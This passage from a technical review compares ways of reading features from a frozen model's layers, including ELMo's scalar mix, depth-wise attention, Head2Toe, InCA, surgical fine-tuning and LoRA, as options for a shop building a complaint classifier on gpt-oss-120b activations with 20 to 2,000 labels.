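Twenty labels are too few for the shop to choose a layer by running a sweep, because even cross-validation on all 20 gives each score a standard error of about 9 points. If the shop fixes the layer in advance, it can use every label to train the probe. Odonnat and colleagues tested their 60%-depth rule with 16 to 32 labels on two-class tasks. SGI is a reasonable alternative for an encoder if the user has plenty of unlabelled text, but a gain of 0.11 points is little reason to prefer it for the shop's decoder.

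With 200 labels, the shop could use cross-validation to compare a few layers, such as the last layer and those at 40%, 60% and 80% depth. If all four were equally good, the top score would be about 1.5 points too high, compared with 2.9 points when comparing 32 layers. The difference between two layers would still have a standard error of 2 points, so a one-point lead shouldn't override earlier evidence for a particular depth. LOES could choose layers with this many labels, but joining four layers of gpt-oss-120b would give the final probe 11,520 features to fit with 200 examples. The published results for LOES don't cover that situation.

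With 2,000 labels, a full sweep becomes reasonable. The shop could set aside 500 messages for a final test and use cross-validation on the other 1,500. The difference between two layers would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, small enough to detect most gains of two points but not gains of half a point. The shop could also try LOES and compare it with four evenly spaced layers, since random layers did well on ModernBERT. The chosen probe's accuracy on the 500 test messages would have a standard error of 1.8 points.

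## Combining layers with learned weights

A layer sweep selects one layer and discards the others, even if some features are easier to read from them. Layer mixing instead combines several layers into one representation, using weights learned for the task. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple form that later papers still use as a baseline. Its language model, ELMo, has two recurrent layers, each running in both directions through the text. These layers and the initial word vector give three vectors for every word.

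### The scalar mix

The scalar mix has one weight w_l for each layer and one overall scale γ:

s_l = exp(w_l) / Σ_k exp(w_k)

z = γ Σ_l s_l h_l

The softmax makes the shares s_l positive and sum to 1. ELMo's mix has four parameters. A mix for gpt-oss-120b would have 37, one for each of the 36 layers plus γ, in addition to the 2,881 in the shop's probe. A linear probe could omit γ, since it can rescale its own weights, but Peters and colleagues found that γ helped training.

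The weights train together with the classifier while the pretrained model stays frozen. Suppose that γ is 1 and the classifier is a linear probe with weights v and no offset. Let r_l = v·h_l be the score that the probe would give to layer l's vector by itself, and let r = Σ_l s_l r_l be the score of the mix. For an example with label y and predicted probability p, a gradient step with learning rate η changes each weight by

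Δw_l = η (y − p) s_l (r_l − r)

If the predicted probability for a complaint is too low, the weight rises for every layer that scores above the mix and falls for every layer that scores below it. For example, if two layers have equal shares and scores of 1 and −0.2, the mix scores 0.4, so p is 0.60. If the message is a complaint and η is 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.012 and the second falls by the same amount, which moves the first layer's share from 0.500 to 0.506.

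Peters and colleagues used ELMo on six language tasks. On three of them, they compared a mix of all layers with the last layer alone: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and labelling who did what to whom (SRL). They penalised squared weights at two strengths, and a strong penalty keeps the layers' shares of the mix close to equal. The table gives each task's development-set score without ELMo, then the gain in points from adding it.

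| Task | Without ELMo | Last layer only | All layers, strong penalty | All layers, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.8 | +3.9 | +4.2 | +4.4 |
| SNLI | 88.1 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| SRL | 81.6 | +2.5 | +3.0 | +3.2 |

Most of the improvement came from using ELMo at all. Adding the other layers gained another 0.4 to 0.7 points, and near-equal shares provided at least half of that. Letting the shares vary more freely added 0.2 points on each task, which is about the standard deviation between runs that Peters and colleagues report for SNLI's test set (0.17). The datasets were also large, with over 100,000 questions in SQuAD and about 550,000 sentence pairs in SNLI, so the results are weak evidence of what the shop could expect from 300 messages.

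### Why the shares don't measure importance

A layer's contribution to z depends on the length of its vectors as well as its learned share, so the shares alone are not a reliable ranking of the layers. Suppose one layer's vectors have length 1, another's have length 50, and both layers have a share of 0.5. Their contributions to z have lengths 0.5 and 25. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the second layer accounts for 99.96% of z's squared length. For the contributions to have equal length, the shares would have to be about 0.98 and 0.02, which would make the first layer look about 50 times as important as the second.

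Normalising each layer's vectors before mixing removes this distortion. Peters and colleagues found that it sometimes improved results too.

The shares are still ambiguous after normalisation because layers overlap. If two layers had identical vectors, any split of their combined share would give the same z. Layers in a transformer always overlap somewhat, because each layer's vector contains what earlier modules added to the residual stream. An equal mix of 36 unnormalised layers therefore includes layer 1's addition in full, since all 36 vectors contain it, but only 1/36 of layer 36's addition.

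The penalty also affects the shares. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) compared learned shares across several tasks but left out SRL, where the penalty needed for stable training had made the shares nearly constant. For parsing, the largest shares were at or near the layers where linear probes did best. This agreement is better evidence than the shares alone, because the probes tested each layer separately.

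The scalar mix also gives every feature in a layer the same share. Suppose layer A produces (c, m) and layer B produces (n, d), with all four numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A message is a complaint whenever c + d is positive. The shop needs c from A and d from B, but any share given to A also brings in m, and any share given to B also brings in n. Even with the best shares and probe weights, a linear probe on the mix classifies 75% of messages correctly, no better than a probe on either layer alone, while a linear probe that receives all four numbers classifies every message correctly.

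Speech researchers adopted the scalar mix as a standard tool. SUPERB, a 2021 benchmark for pretrained speech models, feeds a learned weighted sum of a frozen model's layers to a small model for each task. This avoids choosing a layer by hand for tasks as different as recognising words and recognising speakers. But a SUPERB score measures the speech model and the mix together, so it can underrate a model whose useful features are in different layers, as c and d are here.

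### Concatenation and Depth-Wise Attention

Joining the layers' vectors end to end lets a classifier weight every feature separately. It also creates many more weights to fit, such as 103,680 per class for all 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b.

The name-finding experiments by ElNokrashy and colleagues compared concatenation with an attention-based mix. Their version of concatenation, Concat, multiplies each layer's vector z_n by its own matrix and adds the results:

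h = Σ_n W_n z_n

This is the same as joining all the vectors and applying one large matrix. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers with 1,024 numbers per vector, so Concat adds about 25.2 million parameters (24 × 1,024²).

Depth-Wise Attention (DWAtt) calculates new shares for every token. Each layer has a learned key k_n, which depends only on the layer's position in the network. One small network turns the last layer's vector z_L into a query q, and another, separate for each layer, turns that layer's vector into a value v_n. The output is

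h = z_L + Σ_n softmax_n(q·k_n) v_n

DWAtt has about 26.4 million parameters. The baseline, which adds two transformer layers on top of the last one, has 25.2 million, so neither mixing method has a large advantage in size.

The training sets contained 8 to 128 news sentences for each of four classes, or 32 to 512 in total. Every word has a label, so there are more labels than sentences. If useful features are too deep in the model to find with few examples, mixing layers should help most when the training set is smallest.

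Concat's results fit that prediction. With 8 sentences per class and 50 passes through the data, it was the only method that adapted well. DWAtt needed more data but overtook Concat at the larger sizes, leading it by 1.6 points of F1 with 128 sentences per class. The size of Concat's early lead is less clear, because the paper reports 58% in the shortest runs with 8 sentences per class, while its abstract gives few-shot gains of 3.68% to 9.73% and its conclusion mentions gains as high as 30%.

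The early lead is also weak evidence for buried features, because Concat is a linear map, while the baseline has to train two transformer layers on 32 sentences. ElNokrashy and colleagues suggest that Concat's simpler structure may have helped. A linear map of the last layer alone would be a better control, because it would differ from Concat only in the layers it can use. DWAtt's 5.3-point lead over the baseline at 128 sentences per class is more convincing, since both methods are nonlinear.

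Each score is the best its run reached on the development set, which has 3,250 labelled sentences, about 100 times as many as the smallest training set. Someone with only 32 labelled sentences in total wouldn't have enough data to find the same stopping point.

Concat ranked lower on English Wikipedia text. With 384 sentences and 100 passes through the data, DWAtt beat the extra transformer layers by 0.9 points, but Concat fell 1.2 points behind them. Fine-tuning the whole model was still the most accurate way to find names in news. With 8 sentences per class, Concat on a frozen model achieved most of the improvement that fine-tuning did, but with 128, DWAtt achieved just under half.

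Mixing layers did not help RoBERTa fill in hidden words, the task it had learned during pretraining. ElNokrashy and colleagues fine-tuned each version on a small set of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, where lower is better. The unmodified model scored 2.90, DWAtt 2.91 and Concat 3.44. The last layer already suited this task, and Concat, unlike DWAtt, has no path that passes the last layer's vector through unchanged.

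### Attention over the layers of a vision transformer

Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to images in *Beyond the Final Layer*. They take two vectors from each layer of a frozen vision transformer, the CLS summary token and the average of the image patches. A 12-layer model gives 24 vectors, which form the rows of a matrix H. An attention head then computes

K = H W_K, V = H W_V

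output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d_h) V

where d_h is the length of each key. The query q is learned for the task and is the same for every image, while the keys depend on the image. In DWAtt, by contrast, the keys are fixed and the query depends on the input. Both designs can give different inputs different shares, which the scalar mix can't do.

Several heads run in parallel, and a final matrix combines their outputs into one vector for a linear classifier. All layers share the same matrices, so adding layers adds no parameters. For 768-dimensional vectors, the matrices contain about 4.7 million parameters. Ciernik and colleagues used dropout, weight decay and small random changes to the features to limit overfitting.

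They tested nine models on 20 datasets. The models were supervised ViTs, DINOv2 models and CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token, averaged over all models and datasets. It also shows how many datasets had a negative average change.

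| Features and probe | Average gain | Datasets with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, CLS and patch average, linear | +1.3 points | 3 |
| Last layer, CLS and patch average, attention | +1.8 points | 0 |
| All layers, CLS and patch average, linear | +3.8 points | 4 |
| Last layer, every token separately, attention | +5.3 points | 3 |
| All layers, CLS and patch average, attention | +5.5 points | 0 |

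When attention combined the same two kinds of vector, adding the other layers raised the gain from 1.8 to 5.5 points. But attention over the last layer's individual tokens gained 5.3 points without using any other layer. Much of the information missing from the CLS token was evidently still accessible in the last layer's patch vectors, so a good part of the 5.5-point gain may come from making up for a poor readout of the last layer rather than from adding information that layer lacks.

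Mixing layers gave more consistent results, though, and beat attention over the last layer's tokens on 14 of the 20 datasets. The six exceptions included house numbers, traffic signs, cars and aircraft, where small details in particular parts of the image matter. On house numbers, mixing layers improved accuracy by 27.3 points, and attention over the last layer's tokens improved it by 30.3.

On images similar to the pretraining data, such as the pet photographs and CIFAR-10, attention went mainly to the last layers, and accuracy rose by only 0.3 and 0.8 points. On satellite images and facial expressions, attention shifted to the patch averages of intermediate layers, and accuracy rose by 4.4 and 10.1 points. These attention weights need the same caution as the scalar mix's shares, because a layer's contribution also depends on the size of its value vector. The accuracy gains are stronger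 evidence that the satellite and facial-expression tasks benefited from intermediate layers.

The attention probe did not always beat simpler concatenation. On PCAM, a dataset of tissue images, it gained 2.9 points, while a linear probe on all layers concatenated gained 5.3. Ciernik and colleagues attribute the attention probe's smaller gain to overfitting.

A last-layer probe is a weak baseline for a mix of layers when a single earlier layer also beats it. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) instead compares against the best single layer. Across 16 image datasets, its method, which condenses the layers into one vector, beat the best layer by 1.9% on average and by 7.2% on traffic signs. Most of the other methods it tested did not beat the best layer by a substantial margin.

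The paper also reports that its method closed 45% of the gap between the best layer and an oracle, which counts an image as correct if a probe on any layer classifies it correctly. That oracle is too generous to be a realistic target, because in a two-class task, two useless probes that always give opposite answers would give it 100% accuracy.

### One to five labelled images per class

Liao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) designed *EfficientFSL* for few-shot image classification with five classes and one or five labelled images per class (5-way 1-shot and 5-way 5-shot). At every layer of a frozen vision transformer, a small trainable block produces a query, and the layer's frozen attention weights use that query to extract features from the layer's activations. The method then combines the features from all layers in a weighted sum, with weights calculated from the final block's output. To classify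 a new image, it compares the image's vector with the average vector of each class's labelled images, after shifting those averages towards the new images.

With a small vision transformer, the method trains 1.25 million parameters. Liao and colleagues report that it was more accurate on four standard benchmarks than full fine-tuning of the same model and earlier few-shot methods such as FewTURE and SemFew. On one benchmark, FC100, they also compared it with LoRA and two kinds of adapter, which train a similarly small number of added parameters, and it was more accurate.

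Liao and colleagues first trained the added modules on many labelled images from other classes. "One-shot" means only that each new class had one labelled image, not that five labelled images were enough to train the mix. Two of the four benchmarks are subsets of ImageNet, on which the vision transformer was pretrained, so their test classes were new only to the added modules.

The tests on other datasets are more informative. After training on one of the ImageNet subsets, EfficientFSL beat four methods built for transfer to new datasets on birds, cars, places, plants, satellite images and crop diseases. Even these results don't isolate the value of mixing layers, because the method also adds trainable queries and adjusts the class averages.

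With one training image per class, CLIP sometimes performed best when a layer was removed. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the vector from its image encoder with vectors from its text encoder for phrases such as "a photo of a cat". In *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on one image from each of five classes, using four datasets of crop diseases, satellite photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Removing one well-chosen middle layer from the text encoder gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning with the full encoder.

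This might suggest that the removed layer held nothing useful. To check, Zhang and colleagues kept the layer and added some of its output t_i to the final text vector t:

t' = 0.8 t + 0.2 t_i

This is a scalar mix of two layers with fixed shares. It averaged 56.7% over the four datasets, compared with 56.3% for removing the same layer. The difference is small, but it shows that using more of the layer can work at least as well as deleting it. Whether removing a layer helped also depended on the images. The full text encoder did best on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but removing the seventh layer helped on artistic renditions of 200 of the same classes.

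Both figures use the best layer in hindsight. The best layer to remove was the sixth for two of the datasets and the fourth for the other two, and a bad choice reduced average accuracy to 50.7% for removal and 54.1% for the mix. On crop diseases, removing the wrong layer lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. A user with five labelled images has none to spare for finding the right layer. Zhang and colleagues instead train the image encoder to use information from all the text layers, which averaged 58.2% without a search. On chest X-rays, none of these methods did much better than guessing, which would get 20%, and the best score was 22.7%.

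### When a single layer does better

A learned mix of layers can do worse than one of those layers alone. Batra and colleagues compared an ELMo-style scalar mix with their Stable Geometry Index, which chooses layers without labels, on 191 evaluations of text encoders, all using the CLS token. The layers chosen with the index beat the last layer by 0.58 points on average. The learned mix scored 0.83 points below the last layer and 1.41 points below the layers chosen with the index.

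The index led by 2.0 points on classification and 3.7 on sentence similarity, but the two methods were almost equal on classifying sentence pairs.

Overfitting is one possible explanation, although a scalar mix of 12 layers has only 13 more parameters than an ordinary probe. The mix could match the last layer by giving it a share of nearly 100%, but training may not have moved the shares far enough. Batra and colleagues trained their ordinary probes for at most 20 passes in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.001. If the mix used the same settings, a dataset of 4,000 examples would allow about 625 steps. Their optimizer moves each weight by roughly 0.001 per step at most, so one layer's share could rise from 8% to only about 24%.

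The comparison also covers only the CLS token. The best layer for that token is usually late in the network, so a near-equal mix dilutes the late vectors with weaker early ones. The result is a good reason to distrust a scalar mix trained with default settings, but it doesn't show that a single layer beats a well-trained mix, or that the index would outperform the mix on averaged tokens.

A single fixed layer is the sensible starting point for the shop with 20 labels, which are too few to show whether a mix helps. With 300, the shop could use cross-validation to compare that layer with a scalar mix of a few normalised layers, and with their plain average, which needs no learned weights. Under the earlier assumptions, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the shop could not detect a gain as small as ELMo's. Concatenation or an attention mix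 makes more sense with thousands of labels, particularly if different layers do well on different messages.

A single layer is also preferable when the task closely resembles pretraining, or when speed matters, since mixing all layers requires running the whole model. A learned mix may also work poorly under distribution shift. In Uselis and Oh's image networks, the late layers did better on familiar data but were weak on shifted data. Weights learned from familiar data would probably favour those layers too, and the mix would then have the same weakness.

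## Selecting features from every layer, compared with fine-tuning

A learned mix of layers either gives each layer a single weight or trains large matrices to separate the parts of its vector. Evci and colleagues developed Head2Toe for image networks, which instead selects individual entries from every layer's vector and fits one linear classifier to them. They suspected that fine-tuning mostly exposes features the network already has. If so, a linear classifier that uses those features directly should do about as well with a fraction of the resources.

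### Fine-tuning as a weighted sum of activations

Their argument starts from a fully connected network with one output F(x; w), where x is the input and w stands for all the weights. Neuron i has activation h_i, and the weight w_ij connects it to neuron j in the next layer, whose input is z_j = Σ_i w_ij h_i. If fine-tuning changes each weight by a small amount Δw_ij, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

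F(x; w + Δw) ≈ F(x; w) + Σ_(i,j) (∂F/∂w_ij) Δw_ij

The weight w_ij affects the output only through z_j, so ∂F/∂w_ij = h_i ∂F/∂z_j. Grouping the terms by neuron gives

F(x; w + Δw) ≈ F(x; w) + Σ_i c_(i,x) h_i

c_(i,x) = Σ_j (∂F/∂z_j) Δw_ij

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the tuned output is the old output plus a weighted sum of activations from every layer, which looks like a linear probe on the whole network. Evci and colleagues cite earlier work in which weights changed very little during fine-tuning, so this assumption is reasonable.

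The argument has a gap because c_(i,x) depends on the input x, while a linear probe uses the same weights for every input. Suppose the output is ReLU(z), with z = w h + u g, and fine-tuning raises w by 0.1. The output rises by 0.1h for inputs where z is positive but stays at 0 where z is well below zero, so no constant weight on h reproduces both changes. Evci and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence requires the coefficients of the most relevant features to be robust to the input, but they test this only indirectly, through the probe's accuracy.

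The first-order expansion also depends on the output layer's initial weights. Fine-tuning for new classes needs a new output layer, and if its weights start at zero, ∂F/∂z_j is zero for every neuron in the earlier layers, so the first-order sum contains only last-layer activations. To include activations from the other layers, the expansion has to start from an output layer that already fits the new task to some extent, such as a trained last-layer probe.

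### How Head2Toe selects features

The method has six steps:

1. Run the training images through the frozen network and collect activations at many points, 52 of them in ResNet-50.
2. Average the activations over patches of the image. For example, a map with 20 by 20 positions and 128 channels gives 512 features if each patch covers 10 by 10 positions.
3. Scale each layer's features so that together they have length 1. This stops layers with large activations from dominating.
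4. Join the features from all layers. ResNet-50 gave between about 30,000 and 1.7 million features, depending on the patch size.
5. Train a linear classifier on all of them with a group-lasso penalty, and use its weights to rank the features.
6. Keep the highest-ranked fraction and train a new linear classifier on those features, without a penalty. Cross-validation on the training set chooses the fraction, which ranged from 0.1% to 20%.

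The group lasso adds λ Σ_i s_i to the classification loss, where

s_i = √(Σ_j w_ij²)

Here w_ij is the weight from feature i to class j, so s_i is the length of the feature's row of weights. The squared penalty in an ordinary probe pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights. The group lasso pushes each row toward zero with the same strength λ however short the row is. If a feature doesn't reduce the classification loss enough to offset the penalty, all its weights become zero together.

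An ordinary lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, removes weights one at a time. Its penalty is 7 for the row (3, 4) and 5 for the row (5, 0), so it favours a feature that serves only one class. The group lasso penalty is 5 for both rows. The two penalties are identical for the shop's two-class probe, which has one weight per feature.

Gradient descent rarely brings a row to exactly zero, so Head2Toe ranks the features by s_i and applies a cut-off. The ranking is meaningful only if the features have similar scales, so it depends on step 3.

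### Results with 1,000 labelled images

The table averages Evci and colleagues' results on the 19 VTAB-1k tasks for each of the benchmark's three groups: natural photographs, images from specialised cameras, and structured tasks such as counting objects or judging distance.

| Network and tasks | Last-layer probe | Head2Toe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, natural (7) | 65.2% | 70.5% | 63.0% |
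| ResNet-50, specialised (4) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| ResNet-50, structured (8) | 38.1% | 53.7% | 55.9% |
| **ResNet-50, all 19** | 57.0% | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| ViT-B/16, natural (7) | 59.7% | 71.3% | 65.2% |
| ViT-B/16, specialised (4) | 78.0% | 82.6% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B/16, structured (8) | 34.2% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| **ViT-B/16, all 19** | 52.8% | 63.3% | 63.2% |

Head2Toe clearly beat the last-layer probe and matched fine-tuning on average. The group averages give little support to the abstract's further claim that it outperforms fine-tuning on tasks unlike ImageNet. Its largest lead over fine-tuning was on natural photographs, and it trailed on the structured tasks. Head2Toe won five of the eight structured tasks with ResNet-50, where one task accounts for the whole deficit, but only two with ViT-B/16.

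Fine-tuning may also have been a weak baseline. On SUN397, a task with 397 classes, fine-tuning ResNet-50 reached 16.6% accuracy, while the last-layer probe reached 34.4%. Evci and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for Head2Toe but only four for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning took about 200 times as much computation. They disclose this difference, but it makes Head2Toe's 2.2-point lead hard to interpret.

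The difference in computation and storage is much clearer. On average, Head2Toe needed about 0.6% of the computation of fine-tuning and about 1% of the storage per task. It stores only the selected features' positions and their weights, which took 5.7 times as much space as a last-layer probe. Running the adapted model takes about the same amount of computation with either method, since a new image still has to pass through the network.

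### How much the selection matters

Most of Head2Toe's gain over the last-layer probe came from giving the classifier features from the other layers. With ResNet-50, the full gain was 8.8 points. A linear classifier on all the features with an ordinary squared penalty averaged 63.3%, a gain of 6.3 points. A plain lasso on all the features reached 64.6%, and selecting features and retraining added the last 1.2 points.

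Adding features might help regardless of their source, so Evci and colleagues ran a control. They first combined ResNet-50's last-layer features with a similar number from one other layer, picking the best layer in hindsight for each task, and accuracy improved by 3.5% on average. For the control, they took the extra features from the last layer of a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random seed. The control came within 1% of the first result.

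So a good part of the improvement doesn't require intermediate layers. The remaining 1% is uncertain, because the first condition could choose among many layers by test score and the control could not. Still, using intermediate features adds little computation, whereas using a second network doubles it.

Evci and colleagues also compared selecting individual features with selecting whole layers. With the same number of features, selecting them individually was more accurate on average and on almost every task, even though selecting whole layers involves fewer decisions, which could reduce overfitting. Accuracy peaked at around 1,000 of the 29,800 features in this experiment.

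The useful features also differed between tasks. When Head2Toe kept 2,048 features, most pairs of tasks shared less than 20% of them, compared with about 7% for random selections. Features selected for one task usually did worse on another.

These results don't show that Head2Toe would beat every method that selects layers. Its layer-wise versions ranked each layer by the weights of that layer's features and, unlike LOES, had no explicit penalty for overlapping layers.

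### A task that the frozen features could not solve

ResNet-50's deficit comes from one structured task, dSprites location, in which the classifier predicts which of 16 ranges a simple shape's position falls in. The last-layer probe scored 40.4%, Head2Toe 64.9% and fine-tuning 94.8%. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights on the same 1,000 images scored 87.9%.

The last figure counts against the idea that fine-tuning only exposes existing features. Evci and colleagues had argued that if 1,000 images were enough to learn new features, training from scratch would do about as well as fine-tuning. Training from scratch did far worse on most tasks, but on this one it beat Head2Toe by 23 points, so 1,000 labels were enough to learn features that no linear readout of Head2Toe's candidates could replace.

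The pooling step may contribute as much to the problem as the linear classifier. If a shape moves within a patch, the average over that patch can stay almost the same, so pooling removes some information about position before the classifier is applied. Testing this would require a linear probe on the unpooled activations, or a more flexible probe on the pooled ones.

Fine-tuning and feature selection also work well together. Evci and colleagues selected features with Head2Toe, then fine-tuned the network along with the new classifier. This raised accuracy on dSprites location to 94.2%, but accuracy fell sharply on some other tasks, including satellite images, where it dropped to 11.0%. When they used validation accuracy to decide whether to fine-tune for each task, average accuracy over all 19 tasks was 68.0% for ResNet-50 and 67.9% for ViT-B/16, higher than with either method alone.

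Batra and colleagues found a similar pattern with whole layers and full-sized training sets. They compared a frozen probe on four LOES layers of DINOv2-S with last-layer fine-tuning, which trains the whole network with a classifier on its last layer. The probe scored higher on four of seven image datasets, but on Stanford Cars it scored 60.3%, against 76.8% for last-layer fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the classifier attached to three LOES layers had the highest average over the seven datasets, at 82.0%, compared with 80.0% for last-layer fine-tuning and 78.3% for the frozen probe. These figures come from a single random seed.

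### Later methods on the same benchmark

Head2Toe's tie with fine-tuning did not carry over to a much larger model. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) applied a simplified version, without feature selection, to features from all 48 blocks. On VTAB-1k, this scored about 7 points higher than a linear probe but 6 points lower than full fine-tuning. On four other common image datasets, it beat the linear probe only on CIFAR-100. Feature selection might have closed part of the gap, though it added only about a point in the original experiments.

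Later methods train the step that extracts the features, instead of selecting from fixed averages. SynQT, from *Parameter-Efficient and Memory-Efficient Tuning for Vision Transformer* (2024), learns queries that extract task-specific features from the intermediate layers. With ViT-B/16, it beat Head2Toe on 16 of the 19 tasks.

Some methods that change the network's computation also select features. An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a frozen network, and it normally processes every channel, or entry, of a vector. *Revisit Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) selects an eighth of the channels for each task and adapts only those. With 110,000 trainable parameters, it scored 3.4 points higher on VTAB-1k than a standard adapter.

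Gaps of this size can depend on tuning. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared 14 methods that train only a small number of parameters, along with linear probing and full fine-tuning. It systematically tuned settings that earlier papers often left at their defaults, and most of the 14 methods then performed similarly on VTAB-1k.

### InCA: a small attention module on one frozen layer

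A probe on averaged features can fail because of the averaging. *Your representations are in the network* (Dukler, Achille and colleagues, 2023) replaces the average with a small attention module called InCA. The module learns one query vector for the task, uses it to weight the token vectors at a single frozen layer, and passes the result to a linear classifier. Each InCA module attends to all the tokens of one layer, whereas the attention probe of Ciernik and colleagues combines summary vectors from all layers.

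No gradient has to pass through the pretrained network, so modules for many layers can train at the same time from one forward pass per batch. Dukler and colleagues attached modules to 13 points in ViT-L/16 and used the best one for each task. With stored activations, training on a dataset of about 8,000 car photographs took 30 seconds.

They compared InCA with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which is now the most common cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

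W' = W + B A

If W is a 2,880 × 2,880 matrix, B is 2,880 × r and A is r × 2,880. With rank r = 16, the correction has 92,160 trainable parameters, compared with 8.3 million in W. LoRA therefore reduces trainable parameters and storage, but training still has to backpropagate through the network. Unlike a probe, LoRA cannot train on stored features, because its corrections change the activations.

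The table shows ViT-L/16's average error rate over 11 datasets and its error rate on the one where the linear probes did worst, which requires telling aircraft models apart.

| Method | Mean error | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 21.9% | 67.4% |
| Linear probe, best layer | 17.2% | 50.6% |
| InCA, last layer | 11.5% | 21.9% |
| LoRA | 11.3% | 16.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 10.0% | 14.9% |
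| InCA, best layer | 9.8% | 15.6% |

Replacing the linear probe at the last layer with InCA cut the mean error by 10.4 points, and allowing InCA to use other layers cut it by another 1.7. The frozen network already contained most of the information needed to distinguish the aircraft, but averaging followed by a linear classifier could not extract it.

Another experiment supports Evci and colleagues' view of fine-tuning. Dukler and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers above a certain point, then moved that point progressively earlier. Accuracy stopped improving at about the layer where InCA worked best, perhaps because fine-tuning only needed to reach back far enough to use that layer's features. This is a correlation across a handful of datasets, and it doesn't rule out exceptions such as dSprites location.

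Whether InCA matches full fine-tuning also depends on the pretrained model. With one version of the smaller ViT-B/16, InCA's mean error was 15.9% and fine-tuning's was 13.0%. With Swin-L, another transformer, the mean errors were 10.0% for InCA, 10.4% for LoRA and 9.3% for fine-tuning. These results don't show how InCA performs with very small training sets, where noise in the layer sweep would make it harder to choose among 13 layers.

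### Surgical fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also be restricted to a few layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained image networks on a large dataset and then adapted them to a small set of images from a shifted version of it. They updated one block of layers and froze the rest. The best block depended on what had changed:

| What changed | Best block to update | That block only | All layers |
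|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged images (CIFAR-10-C) | first | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| New kinds of object within the same classes (Entity-30) | middle | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Labels reversed, so class 0 becomes class 9 (CIFAR-Flip) | last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| A shortcut that no longer works (CelebA) | last layer | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Two of these cases have a simple explanation. If every image becomes half as bright, doubling the first layer's weights on the pixels restores exactly the values that the later layers were trained on. If someone reverses the labels, the features are still right and only their mapping to classes has to change. Also updating other layers gives the network more ways to overfit the small dataset and lose what it learned before.

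Lee and colleagues tested this idea by adding random noise to the weights of one block and retraining different parts of the network. With noise in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. But with noise in the last layer, retraining the block before it worked just as well as retraining the last layer itself.

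The best layer to fine-tune may differ from the best layer to take frozen features from. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Uselis and Oh got their best frozen features from layer 6 of 8, while Lee and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning the first block. A probe on frozen features has to use activations that the corruption has already affected, whereas new weights in the first block can undo the corruption's effects before they reach later layers.

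Updating the early layers helped with as few as one labelled image per class, and the advantage of updating the first block over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew. These counts exclude the held-out images that Lee and colleagues used to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training. Finding the best block also takes a separate training run for each candidate.

To avoid those runs, they tried scaling the learning rate of each weight matrix or bias vector by its relative gradient norm:

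RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where θ contains the parameters and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the comparison, but usually did worse than the best single block. On reversed labels, for example, it reached 87.7%. *Aletheia* (2026) adapts the idea to LoRA, using a quick gradient measurement before training to decide which layers get corrections.

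### Low-rank fine-tuning in language models, and the number of labels

Recent work on language models mostly compares ways of applying LoRA with each other, not with frozen features. In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA only to the layers that contribute most to changes in the model's internal representations, which cut the number of trainable parameters by up to half while maintaining performance. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) reports a small gain from selecting layers similarly. With 5,000 training examples and rank 16, LoRA on the highest-scoring half of the layers beat LoRA on all layers by 0.2 to 1.9 points in each of eight models.

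Fully training some of a model's layers can work better than LoRA, though the evidence here comes from one narrow task. *FARM* (2026) describes a system that retrieves components for automation rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Fully training the upper 12 of a text encoder's 24 layers gave a top-five retrieval score of 85%, compared with 83% for training all 24, and beat every LoRA version tested.

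*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison between frozen features and LoRA. It uses models that process text, sound and video to predict the brain activity of people watching the television series *Friends*. With Phi-4-MM (4.7 billion parameters), features from layer 20 scored 0.252 when frozen and 0.284 with LoRA, a relative gain of 13%. Apart from LoRA and its learning rate, the two runs were identical. Layer 20 had been chosen using frozen features, so LoRA improved on a good intermediate layer without any advantage from the choice of layer.

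These experiments do not show which method would work best for the shop at 20, 300 or 2,000 labels. Finding out would require comparing frozen features from several layers with LoRA on the same language model, with equal tuning and several training set sizes. The image results suggest only a partial ranking. At 1,000 labels, methods that train the extraction step outperform Head2Toe. With several thousand, InCA, LoRA and full fine-tuning perform similarly on large models. At one image per class, the evidence for surgical fine-tuning covers only known classes under a new kind of image damage, which is an easier problem than learning what a complaint is.

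A more practical reason for the shop to start with frozen features is that it can cross-validate a probe on stored activations in seconds, while LoRA would need a separate training run of gpt-oss-120b for every fold. If the probe is not accurate enough, fine-tuning a smaller model with LoRA is a reasonable next experiment. The shop should score both on the same held-out messages.

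## Detecting what a model represents but does not say

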